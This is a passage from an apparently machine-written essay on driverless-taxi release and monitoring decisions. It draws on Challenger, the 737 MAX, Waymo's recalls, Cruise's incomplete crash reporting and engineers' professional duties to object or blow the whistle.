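Suppose the company caps the rollout at 1 million miles and will stop it early if a second injury occurs. It would have about a 90% chance of stopping the defective version and about a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a version as safe as the current one, which injures about 20 people per 100 million miles. The whole fleet would reach the cap in two weeks. Using only 50 taxis would take nearly five months but give engineers more time to study each incident. The bound on expected deaths depends on the company's guess about the worst case. If the defect made the taxis 50 times as dangerous, the expected number of deaths under the same cap would be 0.6.

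Splitting the mileage unevenly helps when the company knows one city better than another. Suppose the worst credible death rate is twice the human rate in the home city and ten times the human rate in a new, rainier one. Dividing the million miles equally between them gives 0.072 expected deaths in the worst case, while driving 800,000 of those miles in the home city gives 0.043.

### How fast to raise the cap

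Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much longer developers can run a system that has so far operated without a mishap. The calculation starts from the developers' confidence, before release, that the system has no dangerous design fault. If that confidence is 92% and the developers want to be 95% sure of avoiding a mishap in the next period, that period can be five times as long as the system has already run safely. If their starting confidence is 82%, it can be only as long as the past period, and at 50% it can be only a fifth as long.

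If the fleet stayed the same size, two clean months would therefore cover the next ten. A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. A clean year with 500 taxis would add 2,500 taxi-years to the allowance, which a fleet of 20,000 would use up in six and a half weeks.

Few people could honestly claim 92% confidence that a driverless car has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits machines with limited tasks in protected places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. For cars on public roads, they offer only an approximation for early testing. In their example, one test car runs for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If nothing goes wrong, the record then supports running the nine cars for another 4.3 months. Software updates weaken this evidence, as they do other road records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical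 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes attempts to carry confidence across an update, but these rely on assumptions, for example that the update is an improvement.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a type of airliner might make 100 million flights or more, while tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. Regulators can still approve the type, perhaps because they initially need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months or so. Those flights then provide evidence for the larger fleet that will fly in the next six months.

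### What Waymo's paper leaves out

Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They write that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and they refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its own targets. The Safety Board also has no formula for combining the twelve results. It makes a qualitative judgement, and failing one criterion does not automatically block a release.

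A critic can argue that this prevents outsiders from checking the procedure. Waymo chooses the targets, grades the results and approves the release, so a reader cannot tell whether the standard is demanding. A strong result on crashes might also outweigh a weak one on pedestrians, which Koopman's minimum requirements would not allow.

Waymo's defenders can reply that nobody has a sound way to add up such different risks, and that a single score would only hide the judgement. One bad result can still stop a release, though not automatically. According to Favarò and colleagues, single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones.

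The defence seems right about the formula but weak on the missing targets. Waymo could publish its own targets without waiting for the industry to agree, and outsiders could then check whether it had kept to them.

Both sides could cite Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). They accept that a developer may have to release a car that it expects to be safe before it can show this with high confidence. For such a release, they require as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering, close attention to near misses and a strong safety culture. They also reject the argument that the initial standard can be low because later updates will fix the bugs.

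### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening's discussion from testimony.

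The forecast temperature for the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986 was 26°F. On the previous flight with the coldest O-rings, in January 1985, they had been at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, inspected the boosters from that earlier flight and found blackened grease between the seals, which showed that gas had got past the first one. He argued that cold rubber is harder and seals more slowly. NASA asked him to quantify the danger, and he said he didn't have the data to do so.

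On a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended delaying the launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

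Someone on the call also pointed out that gas had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. This objection sounded stronger than it was. The commission found that managers had compared temperatures only for the seven flights with O-ring damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The pattern appears once the undamaged flights are included:

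| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the cutoff between warm and cold flights after seeing the results. The data also could not give a probability of disaster at 26°F, which was far colder than any earlier flight. But they showed that damage was much more common on cold flights, and neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis.

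Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line but took half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs, until each saw he was getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had argued for launching.

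When Thiokol came back on the line with its new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not hear about the dispute. The launch director later said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about it.

Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that before the Challenger launch his team had instead tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. The change matters because even a dangerous launch usually succeeds. If the cold gave Challenger a one in five chance of disaster, nobody could have proved either that the launch would fail or that it was safe, so whichever side had the burden of proof would have lost, as in the earlier taxi example.

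### How damage came to seem normal

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. NASA and Thiokol kept flying and worked out how much damage a seal could survive. By 1984 they predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion and had shown in a laboratory that a seal could still work with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. In 1985 a seal in a different joint lost 0.171 inches. NASA then imposed a formal launch constraint, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row.

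The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe return made people more confident about the next flight. Mulloy mentioned 24 successful flights when he argued against the new temperature rule. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss show only that the chance of losing a shuttle was below about 1 in 8 per flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because managers appeared to have knowingly broken rules. She says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the original documents changed her mind. She found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and followed it. After each flight, engineers examined the damage, made a repair or adjustment, and saw the next shuttle return safely, so they came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan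 called this the "normalization of deviance". AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, adds that knowledge was scattered across the organisation and that people explained away unwelcome test results.

The commission put more weight on pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Both explanations can be true, since years of accepted damage would have made the engineers' warning easier to dismiss that night. But they suggest different remedies, because replacing a few managers might reduce the pressure, but their successors would still inherit the old idea of acceptable damage. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's explanation. Foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing, another seven people died, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on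 Challenger.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

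*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the crashes on production pressure, poor FAA oversight and faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. It also finds that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. According to AirInsight (2020), the committee concluded that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed internal concerns about MCAS.

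Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis for the FAA listed MCAS as able to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, but the version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

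*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the 737 MAX as an example of how wrong an assessment before release can be. Strigini (2025) uses invented numbers to show how much this possibility matters. If nine in ten newly certified airliner models have an accident once in 10 million flights, but one in ten has an accident once in 100, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the model is one of the bad ones, so refining the 1 in 10 million estimate does little to inform the release decision.

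### Rules for the meeting

These cases suggest four rules for the people who meet to approve a release:

1. Those who want to release must show that their evidence covers this version and these conditions. Someone who objects doesn't have to prove that the system will fail.
2. At least one person who is not responsible for the schedule or for keeping a customer happy can block the release. Only a named superior can overrule that person, and must give reasons in writing.
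3. The chair asks each specialist by name for a view. Any objection goes to the final decision-maker in the objector's own words.
4. The company writes down in advance which results would stop the release. Any design change since the safety assessment also stops it until someone has reassessed the affected parts.

Thiokol effectively had a veto, because Hardy would not launch against its advice. The veto failed because the managers who held it also had to keep NASA as a customer. Waymo's procedure seems strongest on the fourth rule, because it sets targets in advance. Favarò and colleagues stress open communication and give senior leaders direct access to the technical experts, but they don't explain how the Safety Board records a disagreement.

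The rules may lead people with a veto to say no too often, because they are more likely to be blamed for an accident than for a delay. With Challenger, waiting might have done very little harm. In an earlier call that evening, Thiokol had suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon.

Holding back a software update also usually does little harm, because the old version keeps running. Suppose the fleet's current version causes 0.15 deaths a year, and an update would reduce that by 10% but has a one in ten chance of containing the fivefold defect. Waiting a month to investigate would fail to prevent about 0.001 expected deaths, while putting the update on every taxi for that month would risk about 0.011 extra deaths. If the update instead fixed a fault that was already hurting people, waiting could be more dangerous, and the people who wanted to wait would have to justify the delay.

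## Watching the system in service and deciding when to stop

The taxi company will learn more about its taxis from a year on the road than from all its earlier tests, if it records the right events. It also has to decide in advance which results would make it restrict the taxis or take them off the road. Otherwise each harmless incident can make the next one seem normal, as happened with O-ring damage before the Challenger disaster.

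### What to count

Crashes matter most, but they are rare. The company also needs leading indicators, which are events that warn of serious harm before it occurs, such as near misses and traffic violations. It should also check the assumptions in its safety case, because a false assumption can make the taxis dangerous before anyone gets hurt. With partly invented numbers, its limits for the 500 taxis might look like this:

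| Event | Expected number | Limit | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries | 0.4 a month | 3 in a month | Stop the fleet until the release board has reviewed each case |
| Hard braking for a pedestrian | 40 a month | More than 60 in a month | Go back to the previous software |
| Taxis running a red light | Almost none | 2 in 30 days | Avoid that type of junction |
| People stepping out 10 metres ahead on busy streets | 2 in two months | 8 in two months | Lower the speed limit near parked vehicles |

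Suppose an update doubles both injuries and hard braking by the taxis. The injury limit would have only about a 5% chance of catching this in the first month, while the hard-braking limit would have about a 99% chance. If nothing had changed, the injury limit would give a false alarm about once every ten and a half years, and the hard-braking limit about once every 70 years.

Hard braking can also drop because an update makes the detector miss more pedestrians, so the taxis brake for fewer of them. The company therefore needs a lower limit on hard braking as well as an upper one, and someone has to review recordings of streets where the taxis did not brake.

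The last row of the table is used to check how often people step out in front of the taxis. The 20 mph limit on busy streets in the earlier example assumed a rate at which the acceptable share of these events ending in serious injury was 1 in 100. If people step out four times as often as assumed, the acceptable share falls to 1 in 400. At 20 mph the chance of serious injury is 1 in 200, so the taxis would have to slow down even if they had not yet hit anyone.

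Regulators have also begun to collect leading indicators. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes state rules that require companies to report hard braking, stranded vehicles and system failures, along with the miles driven. The new UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

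Waymo had to stop its freeway service twice in 2026 for much the same fault. It describes the first episode in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards.

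The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars. All of them had new software by 29 June. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that public freeway rides began returning on 29 July, first in Phoenix.

Two months later, Waymo's cars were in closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of incidents from the recall documents. *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) gives the date of Waymo's first response, and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (Tiền Phong) gives the date of the limits that followed.

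| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo's cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating scope to keep its cars away from closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars drive through lanes closed off with cones |
| 10–11 November | Waymo adds further limits, and all 4,488 cars have an interim remedy |
| 11 November | The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
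| 12 November | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 17 November | The DMV announces its ban, and Waymo says it is suspending freeway rides in other states too |
| 19 November | Waymo files the recall |

None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November Waymo still had no final remedy, according to Rivers, so its cars stayed off freeways.

The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

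### When an earlier rule would have acted

Suppose that when Waymo resumed freeway rides, it had committed to stopping them if two cars entered closed lanes within 30 days, and to keeping them stopped until engineers had explained both cases and fixed the cause.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives dates for two of the autumn incidents. Three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. If these four cars account for four of the eight incidents up to 6 November, the other four incidents happened between 1 October and 4 November, and at least two of them must have been within 30 days of each other. The rule would therefore have stopped freeway rides before the Burlingame incident and prevented at least six of the eleven incursions.

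The rule would rarely have stopped the service without good reason. If the June software had cut the incidents to one a year, chance alone would have produced two within 30 days only about once in 13 years. At Waymo's October rate, the second incident would have come after nine days on average.

A stricter rule, to stop freeway rides the first time a recalled fault came back, would have stopped them at the first incident in October. It would also lead to more needless stops, because a single incident can have an unrelated cause. A rule for what to do after 6 November would have helped much less, because Waymo and the DMV both acted within two days of the incidents on 9 November.

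The change on 6 November was probably too weak because it depended on knowing where the closures were. Road crews can move cones at any time, and the cars had sometimes failed to recognise them. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether doesn't require anyone to detect a closure.

### Acting on a rare fault when average safety is good

Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports both the DMV's complaint about repeated incursions and Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both can be true, because an average showing that the cars prevent many crashes on ordinary trips doesn't establish that they are safe around road workers.

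Eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence that the fault is harmless. They show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a collision is below about 24% per incident. Eleven incidents in 40 days is also a high rate, about 100 a year.

A rough calculation shows when stopping would save lives. Waymo drives a little over 200 million miles a year. Suppose a tenth of these are on freeways, where human drivers would cause 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars would cause no deaths there apart from those due to a fault, and every passenger switched to a human-driven car, stopping freeway rides would lead to about 0.12 deaths a year. A fault that occurs 100 times a year would cause more deaths than that if each incident had more than about a 1 in 800 chance of killing someone. That seems quite possible for a car driving at speed through a lane where people are working.

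The risk also falls on road workers in particular, and Koopman's minimum requirements would rule out a large increase in danger to them even if total deaths fell. The fault's return undermines a claim in the safety case, because it showed that the engineers had not understood or controlled a hazard they thought they had fixed.

The case for a complete shutdown is much weaker, because Waymo's cars can still prevent crashes on city streets, where they continue to operate (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The state's April 2026 rules let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs, or where, how fast or in what weather they drive, without banning them entirely.

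### The school-bus recall

A fault that looks fixed may still occur, only less often, or may have more than one cause. Waymo's problem with school buses began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. As a result of the change, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

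Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, for which police had not issued a citation. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and still decided to recall the software on 3,067 cars. Police had issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions.

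The Austin school district had counted 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, an NHTSA official, emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend service around schools because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

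Waymo had little road evidence for this so soon. The 12 citations came over 51 days, or about one every four days. Even if no new case had occurred in the 18 days between the end of the update and the Axios report, Waymo could conclude from the rule of three only that the rate had fallen by about 29%. Showing that it had halved would take about 26 days without a case, and school holidays wouldn't count. Waymo could also use simulations and track tests, but these would cover only the causes its engineers had thought of.

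A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus at about 7:55 a.m. The car's system prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better. If Waymo had agreed to the district's request, the car would have been parked, with little loss to anyone because it had no passengers.

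In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

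These statements are compatible, because the first fix may have been inadequate and later changes may have worked. But citations are an incomplete measure, because someone has to see a violation and report it, and schools were closed for the summer during part of the period. A better test would count every encounter with a stopped school bus and how many the system handled incorrectly. The company should also set its limit on passing stopped school buses, whether the cause is software or a remote assistant.

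Waymo has responded to some faults much faster than others. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

| Fault | First known event | First limit or fix | Decision to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 44 days later | 71 days later |
| Freeway construction, spring | 11 April 2026 | At least 9 days later | 58 days later |
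| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | The same day | 4 days later |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn | 1 October 2026 or soon after | About 5 weeks later | About 6 weeks later |

The third column matters most for safety, because a recall sometimes only formally records a fix that the cars already have. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates and chains. Waymo's whole fleet had improved software by 26 December 2024, but the company's Safety Board did not decide on the recall until 1 May 2025.

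### Controlling updates

The school-bus fault arose because a new prediction method interacted badly with an older feature. Testing the new method alone might not have revealed the fault. Before each update, developers therefore need to retest what the system could already do, including staying behind a stopped school bus.

Releasing the update to a few cars first would not have been enough. If the whole fleet has one citation every four days, a tenth of the fleet will have one about every six weeks. A two-week trial would have only about a 28% chance of producing one. Staged release works well for faults that happen often, but for rare ones the company needs targeted tests and a quick way to restore the old software.

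The US medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses a more formal method. Normally a manufacturer needs a new review before it makes a significant change to an approved device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The plan has three parts:

- A description of each planned change.
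- A protocol for making and testing it, with the results it must achieve.
- An assessment of its benefits and risks, and how the company will control the risks.

If a change follows the approved plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

Suppose a program finds 92% of the tumours in chest scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on new scans, provided tests show with 95% confidence that it still finds at least 90%. A test set with 500 tumours is only just large enough to show this if the new version also finds 92%. It is much too small to show the same for each of five age groups. A manufacturer that wants to protect every group must therefore collect far more scans before it starts retraining.

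The plan works because the manufacturer sets the passing result before it sees the new version, and an outside reviewer has agreed to it. It suits changes a company can foresee, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. Many updates to driverless cars respond to surprises, so the plan suits them less well. A robotaxi company could still agree on plans with a regulator for routine changes and leave new capabilities, such as freeway driving, for a full review.

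### Police and fire crews

Crash counts are a poor measure of the interference with first responders that NHTSA warned about in July 2026, because a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

California's rules from April set requirements that officials can check. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of getting the message. Limits work well for these response times because a company can measure them every day and test them in drills instead of waiting for a real fire.

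A car also has to obey an officer standing in the road. In May 2026 a Waymo stopped correctly for a police officer's hand signal at a junction. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November. This was a single collision, but it came from a general fault in the software, which did not reliably keep following an instruction once the officer was out of sight.

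### Cruise and candour with regulators

Regulators depend on companies for much of what they know about crashes. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits partly because it left out the most important fact about a crash.

In the San Francisco crash described earlier, on the night of 2 October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi then pulled over automatically with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

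Cruise's representatives met state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. The representatives relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials the video only up to the first stop. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

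On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

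All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials or left out, not for the crash itself. The first collision was mainly another driver's fault, so Cruise's staff were eager to correct news reports that blamed the robotaxi. But the dragging showed a fault in Cruise's own system, and officials needed to know about it to decide whether the other cars should keep driving. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet like the example company's, that means once every five months to four years.

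A company should therefore state the worst known fact plainly in its first report, and correct the report as soon as it learns more. Giving officials a video or data file in which they might find the fact is not enough. Someone should also compare what the engineers know with what the company has told the regulator, because at Cruise the people who knew the worst fact did not make sure that officials knew it too.

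Being open about faults can put a company at a disadvantage. Waymo found its first school-bus violation itself and reported the freeway incidents of 9 November to NHTSA, as Infobae notes. A competitor that looked less carefully would have had less to report and might have seemed safer. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by requiring every company to report the same events, as California now does for hard braking, and by punishing concealment more severely than self-reported faults.

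## What the individual engineer owes and can do

Suppose an engineer at the taxi company believes the new version of the pedestrian detector misses people in dark clothes at night. She has told her manager, but the release board has approved the version anyway. She now has to decide whether and how to take the matter further.

### What the professional codes require

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has the most specific rules for engineers who are overruled. It requires engineers to hold public safety "paramount". If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. They must not sign plans that fall short of engineering standards, and if the employer insists, they must tell the authorities and leave the project. They must also keep their employers' information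 confidential, except where the law or the code requires disclosure.

The code of IEEE, the international body for electrical and electronics engineers, also makes safety paramount. Members must "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public, but the code doesn't specify to whom.

The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (2018) requires members of the ACM, the main American society for computing professionals, to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. Members should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because misguided reports can also do harm. The code also requires developers of machine learning systems to reassess a system often, or not deploy it, if nobody can reliably predict its future risks.

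In Britain, the Engineering Council's *Guidance on Risk* (2021) says engineers should challenge assumptions, take weak warning signs seriously and avoid "hiding behind regulations". It also says they should make risk decisions in line with their organisation's "risk appetite", the risk it is willing to accept. That last point is little help to an engineer who thinks her company accepts too much. The Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing* (2025) is firmer, and describes an ethical responsibility to act on any "material and unmanaged risk" that harms others.

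| Body | Who has to follow its rules | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Its members, though state boards apply similar rules to all licensed engineers | Loss of the licence, which only a state board can impose |
| IEEE | Its members | Loss of membership |
| ACM | Its members | Expulsion |
| Engineering Council | Registered engineers and members of the engineering institutions | Removal from the register |

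Only the first of these sanctions can stop someone from doing licensed work. An expelled ACM member can keep writing software for driverless cars, and most British engineers can work without being on the register. Expulsion is also rare. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision of the ACM code, as saying that discipline under the previous version "didn't happen a lot". Under ACM's published procedures, a member who contests a complaint can have a hearing before the society's council, where three-quarters of all council members must vote for a sanction.

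### Why most developers have no licence

American states license engineers, and a licensed engineer must sign the plans for a public bridge, for example. But most states don't require a license for engineers who work on their employer's products. This "industrial exemption" covers most engineers who design cars and aircraft, including those who design the software.

From 2013 to April 2019, software engineers could take a licensing exam in their field. NCEES, the council that ran it, dropped it because only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. IEEE-USA InSight says one reason was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. Those who have that background can still take a computer engineering exam. The exemption probably mattered more, because few employers required the licence.

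The main argument for licensing is that it would give an engineer's refusal more force. If the law required a licensed engineer to sign each release, a company whose engineer refused would have to find another who was willing to risk their own licence. The 2018 gas explosions in Massachusetts, which killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings, are some evidence that the exemption from licensing can be dangerous. The gas company had planned the work that led to them without a licensed engineer's approval. After investigating, the NTSB urged the state to end its exemption for utilities, and the state did so within months.

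The ACM decided in 1999 to oppose licensing software engineers because it considered the idea premature and unlikely to improve software. Part of that objection still seems strong for learned components. Nobody knows how to prove that a neural network will detect every pedestrian, so an exam can't test that skill the way it can test how to calculate the load on a beam. A licence might then reassure the public more than it should. Licensing would also make hiring slower and more expensive, including the hiring of people who could make the taxis safer.

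A compromise would be to license only the few people who approve safety-critical releases. Similarly, the FAA lets some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. But the House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found cases in which such employees at Boeing had failed to protect the public. Licensing would give the public little protection if employers could still punish license holders for refusing to approve a release.

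### Whether a code changes what developers do

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company had strong ethical standards, while the others read that its culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. For each of 11 situations, participants then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

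The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. One of the largest gaps was in the situation about a responsibility to report, where 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of the others. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would fail to detect a true difference of 20 percentage points more than 40% of the time. So it shows that reading the code has no dramatic effect, but it can't rule out a useful one. It also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results.

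One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. Among the 105 professionals, 42 would have written it, and only one mentioned the scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about real disasters may work better than giving them principles. That is plausible, but the students who knew about Volkswagen may already have cared more about ethics.

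### Robbie Miller's email

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving test operations, did roughly what the codes ask. On 13 March 2018, five days before one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, he warned executives and company lawyers that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He added that the cars shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles, a rate at which the example fleet would hit something four or five times a day.

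Miller also complained that some of the people supervising the cars seemed poorly trained or vetted, and he proposed putting a second operator back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018). Corbett (2018) reports in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that the head of the self-driving division was among those who received the email.

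Miller left Uber the same month. The company stopped its tests after the crash and returned to public roads in December with two operators in each car, as Miller had asked. The public learned of his email only that month, when the news site The Information published it.

Uber could have adopted Miller's remedy within a day by pairing its operators and parking half the cars. Still, five days is a short time for a large company to respond, and a second operator might also have missed Herzberg. A limit set in advance would have helped more than a better email. If Uber had committed to stop testing after five damaging incidents in a month, it would have stopped around 10 February, before Miller had to persuade anyone.

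### Five steps, from a memo to the press

The engineer at the taxi company can begin by writing a technical objection. She should name the software version and the hazard, give the evidence, ask for a specific action by a specific date, and say what result would change her mind. For example, she might ask the company to keep using the old version at night until the new one has passed 300 staged tests with a dummy in dark clothes.

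An engineer doesn't need to be sure she is right before she objects. The update in the earlier example would cut the fleet's 0.15 deaths a year by 10%, but might instead raise them to 1.5 if it has a defect. Holding it back for checks leads to fewer expected deaths if the chance of a defect is above about 1 in 90. But if engineers objected to every 1-in-90 doubt, managers would soon stop reading the objections, so she should save formal ones for doubts she can support with evidence.

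An engineer who writes a memo about a danger risks little except some goodwill. British law protects workers who tell their employer about a danger. In the United States, employers can generally fire someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, but federal law prohibits vehicle manufacturers from punishing employees who report a safety defect to the company or the government. A similar law covers aviation.

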